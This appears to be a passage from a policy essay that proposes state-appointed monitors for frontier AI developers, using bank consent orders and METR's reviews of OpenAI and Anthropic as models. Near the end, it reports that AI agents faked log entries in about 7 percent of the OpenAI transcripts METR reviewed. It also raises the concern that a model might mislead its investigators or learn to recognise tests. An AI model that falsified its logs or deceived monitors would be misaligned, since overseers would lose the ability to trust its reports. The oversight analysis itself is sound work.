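At first, METR's visiting team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back and provided most of the rest. METR then significantly expanded and revised its report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a less willing company could have withheld the remaining transcripts.

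Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both remove any non-public information from the published reports. OpenAI removed little that mattered to the conclusions, apart from some cuts that METR describes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that important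 evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves.

METR (2026) still published criticism in May, finding that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen in other projects. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of a different report, on sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, for a review in March.

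Anthropic's August risk report shows why it helps a monitor to see the private version. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought the factor was probably just under two but could plausibly be higher. METR, which saw the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. DIGIT receives only developers' own summaries, so it could not have made that assessment.

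Developers have since offered closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

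Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. This is true of any voluntary arrangement. A bank supervisor, however, doesn't need the bank's permission, and a bank that dismisses a DFS monitor breaks its consent order.

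A DFS monitor sends everything to the regulator and nothing to the public, while METR publishes what the developer allows, and no regulator has a right to the rest of its findings. An order for an AI developer could require both a full report to the state and a shorter public one.

### A hypothetical consent order

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer's framework requires a risk assessment before employees make wide use of any new model. The developer began using six new models internally in the past year and states that it assessed all six, but its records show that it skipped two of the assessments.

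If the two skipped assessments and the false statement count as three violations, the highest possible penalty is $7 million. Assume that the developer prefers to settle, that the settlement is lawful, and that the attorney general signs for the state while DIGIT receives the reports. The main terms might look like this:

| Subject | Draft term | Supporting case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection and conflicts | The state picks the monitor. Team members disclose any work for frontier developers in the past three years, and any close personal ties to them. Nobody who owns shares in a frontier developer may serve. | Coinbase and Block, where DFS chose; the disclosure rule after the Deloitte case |
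| Scope | The monitor checks every internal-use assessment that the framework has required in the past two years, in all the developer's offices. | BTMU, where the consultant could test foreign branches |
| Access | The monitor may interview any employee alone, read all relevant logs and use any internal model on the developer's premises. | Ocwen, which had to give immediate access to staff and records |
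| Test method | The monitor compares the developer's assessments with its computing records and repeats a sample of them. | Standard Chartered's rulebook test; Block's sample of transactions |
| Reports | The monitor reports to the state after 60 days and then every quarter. The developer has 30 days to object to a recommendation, and the state decides. The monitor also publishes a short summary. | Deutsche Bank's objection procedure; the public summary has no DFS precedent |
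| Cost | The developer pays, under a budget that the state approves. | All the DFS monitorships |
| Ending | The monitor leaves once three new models in a row have had every required assessment on time. After 18 months, the state needs a judge's approval to continue. | Ocwen's benchmarks; Standard Chartered's six years, as a warning |
| Limit on deployment | The developer uses the two unassessed models only for testing until it has assessed them. It may not make wide internal use of a new model until the monitor confirms that the assessment took place. | The limits on dollar clearing at Standard Chartered and on new loans at Ocwen |

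The ban on owning shares should not be controversial, because Anthropic already says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The ban might exclude some former employees of AI companies, who often receive shares as part of their pay, unless they sell them first.

The monitor's scope is narrow in subject but covers the whole company. Covering the whole company should make the monitor less likely to miss a problem in another office, as happened at Standard Chartered. Limiting the subject should make it less likely that the assignment is too broad for the monitor to check individual cases, as happened at Deutsche Bank.

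Someone at the company must also be responsible for fixing the problems, because the monitor cannot order employees to carry out an assessment. NYDFS's 2014 order with Standard Chartered required the bank to appoint an executive to oversee this work, who reported directly to the chief executive and gave monthly progress updates. The same requirement would suit an AI developer.

The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU) case suggests giving the monitor a right to interview employees alone, because the bank's staff eventually had to bring someone from the regulatory affairs office to their interviews. Employees could still bring their own lawyer if they wanted one.

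The monitor should work on the developer's premises and take as few records off-site as possible, since a firm that holds an AI developer's records becomes a target for attackers itself. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and later probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

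### How the monitor would test the assessments

The most useful part of the order is probably the test method. It adapts the rulebook test from Standard Chartered by comparing the framework with records of how employees used each model:

1. The monitor lists every new model that employees used, working from computing and access records rather than from the safety team's own list. This should catch models that the safety team never heard about.
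2. For each model, the monitor works out which tests the framework required and when they were due. Suppose there are six models and each needed four tests, which makes 24.
3. The monitor looks for the original output of each test and checks its date against the date when wide use began. Two models have no tests at all, so 16 of the 24 remain. Perhaps three of those came a week late.
4. The monitor repeats four of the 16 on stored copies of the models and sees whether the results are similar.
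5. The monitor compares everything with what the developer told the public and DIGIT.

The repeated tests could be useful even if the developer considers them unnecessary because its records show that somebody already ran them. A test that a hurried employee set up badly could look complete in the records and still provide little evidence about the model. The alerts that Coinbase's contractors cleared also looked complete on paper.

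AI agents can fake entries in their logs, a problem that bank records mostly don't have. METR estimates that agents did so in about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated. All the faked entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden changes. The monitor should therefore use copies of the logs from a system that the models cannot edit, and compare some of them with independent records such as computing use.

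A monitor would also struggle with the volume of records. METR could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so it gave much of the work to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also ran on one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. A monitor would have the same problem if it used the developer's own model. It could reduce the risk by using another company's model for part of the work and having people check a random sample, although the developer might object to giving its logs to a competitor's system.

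This kind of checking can be expensive. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits during the six days. A monitor who used computing at that rate for 60 days would need about $4 million of it, more than half of the maximum penalty in the example. The cost to the developer would be lower if it ran its own models for the monitor, because it would pay only for the computing and not its usual profit margin. Checking whether 24 tests took place should also need far less computing than METR's investigation.

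### Disputes, publication and the limit on new models

The developer will sometimes think that a recommendation is useless or that the monitor is straying outside the order. Similar disputes have arisen with federal monitors. Larence (2009), in *Corporate Crime*, told a congressional subcommittee that the Justice Department could better explain its role in resolving them. Deutsche Bank's 2017 order set out a procedure for handling such disputes. The draft copies that procedure but gives the developer less time to object than the bank had, because models change faster than bank compliance programmes.

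METR's reports are a better template for the public summary than anything from DFS. The developer could remove trade secrets and security details, but the monitor could state whether the removed material mattered to the findings. The summary should always include the number of assessments required, completed, late and missed. The developer should have no right to remove these numbers, because they don't help a competitor build a better model.

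The monitor only confirms that an assessment has taken place. It does not decide whether the model is safe enough, because that would give a private firm a veto over the developer's products. A slow monitor could still cause long delays, so the order should give it five working days to answer and let the state grant permission if it misses the deadline. Standard Chartered's restrictions lasted more than five years, which would be far too long to wait for an AI model.

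The limit does not affect the developer's existing public products, because the violation concerned internal use. It should still matter to the company, because its researchers would want the new models as soon as possible. It also gives the developer a reason to cooperate that a $7 million penalty does not.

The order should also provide for one more check a year after the monitor leaves, because of the research on relapse. This check would replace the later examination that DFS requires before it confirms that a company has satisfied an order. The developer would have to agree in advance to let the monitor return for a few weeks.

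### A standard that the developer writes itself

Bank monitors apply detailed rules that the banks did not write, such as DFS's regulation on transaction monitoring. An AI developer writes its own framework, so it could respond to a monitor by rewriting the framework to require less.

This difference is a little smaller than it looks, because Standard Chartered's rulebook was also the bank's own document. The order can also address rewriting directly by requiring the monitor to test, throughout the monitorship, against the internal-use rules in force on the day the developer signed, unless the state approves a change. The developer could still add stricter tests or publish a new framework for everything else.

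That would not help if the framework was vague from the beginning. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, doubts the whole idea of auditing developers at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible.

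Cotra's criticism applies much more strongly to the claim that a model is safe than to the claim that a company ran a particular test. The hypothetical order concerns only the second claim, which a monitor can check without knowing whether the test was a good one. So a monitor is better suited to catching a developer that breaks a specific promise than one that promises very little.

The monitor could still say that a test looked inadequate. Outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning without an official standard, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's staff survey. But under an order like this one, the monitor's criticism would be advice, because the state could not treat a poorly designed survey as a breach if the framework never required a better one.

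### Reviewers with ties to the developers

Relatively few people can judge tests of frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers, hope to work for them, or know people who do. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules that apply to accountants. He also thinks it has too few people for the job.

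METR acknowledges in its report on OpenAI that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. DFS worried about the same kind of pressure on consultants.

A state order would remove some of this pressure, because the monitor would not need the developer's goodwill to gain or keep access, though it might still want invitations from other developers. The growth of voluntary reviews also worsens the shortage in one respect, because an evaluator that works for several developers has more ties to disclose when a state needs a monitor. The draft therefore requires disclosure of past work, as the Deloitte rules did, instead of banning everyone who has done any.

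The shortage matters less if the monitor's team doesn't consist entirely of AI specialists. Most of the work in the hypothetical is comparing dates, access records and test files, which a forensic accountant with some technical help could do. The monitor would need specialists mainly to repeat the tests and judge whether the results were plausible. Martinez also recommends teams that combine legal knowledge with industry expertise. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, METR and the consulting firm Accenture, so mixed teams seem practical.

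A small team may be enough to monitor an AI developer. Dan Ray, a federal monitor whom Daily Journal interviewed, visited plants around the world with up to four accountants and lawyers. METR's team at Anthropic was smaller. One kind of assessment at one developer might need five or six people, at least if the company kept reasonable records.

### Models that change during the term

A two-year monitorship is long by the standards of AI development. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, a two-year term would cover four years of progress at the earlier rate. METR thinks the true speed-up could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, in which case the term would cover about two and a half or six years of progress. A monitor's detailed report on the developer's current models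 could easily be out of date before the developer had finished responding to it. The consultant's report at Coinbase became outdated in a similar way, through the company's growth alone.

The draft order tries to avoid this by having the monitor check the developer's procedure each time a new model arrives. It doesn't matter much if the first model is obsolete by the end, because the monitor is checking whether the developer keeps assessing new ones on time. Rapid change also lets a developer meet the condition of three successful models sooner. A developer that introduces a model every two months could meet it in about six months.

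Outside reviewers can also finish sooner than the DFS monitors did at Standard Chartered and Deutsche Bank, which spent years under monitors. METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of their investigation on 29 July, and METR published its report four weeks later, on 26 August. That investigation had a limited scope, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full one could take weeks or months.

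This approach cannot keep the tests themselves useful. A developer might run the same four tests on every model, on time and without mistakes, while the models become able to recognise the tests or become dangerous in ways the tests don't measure. The monitor would probably notice and could recommend new tests. If the developer objected, the state could decide the matter under the order, but it would be deciding a technical question on which experts may well disagree.
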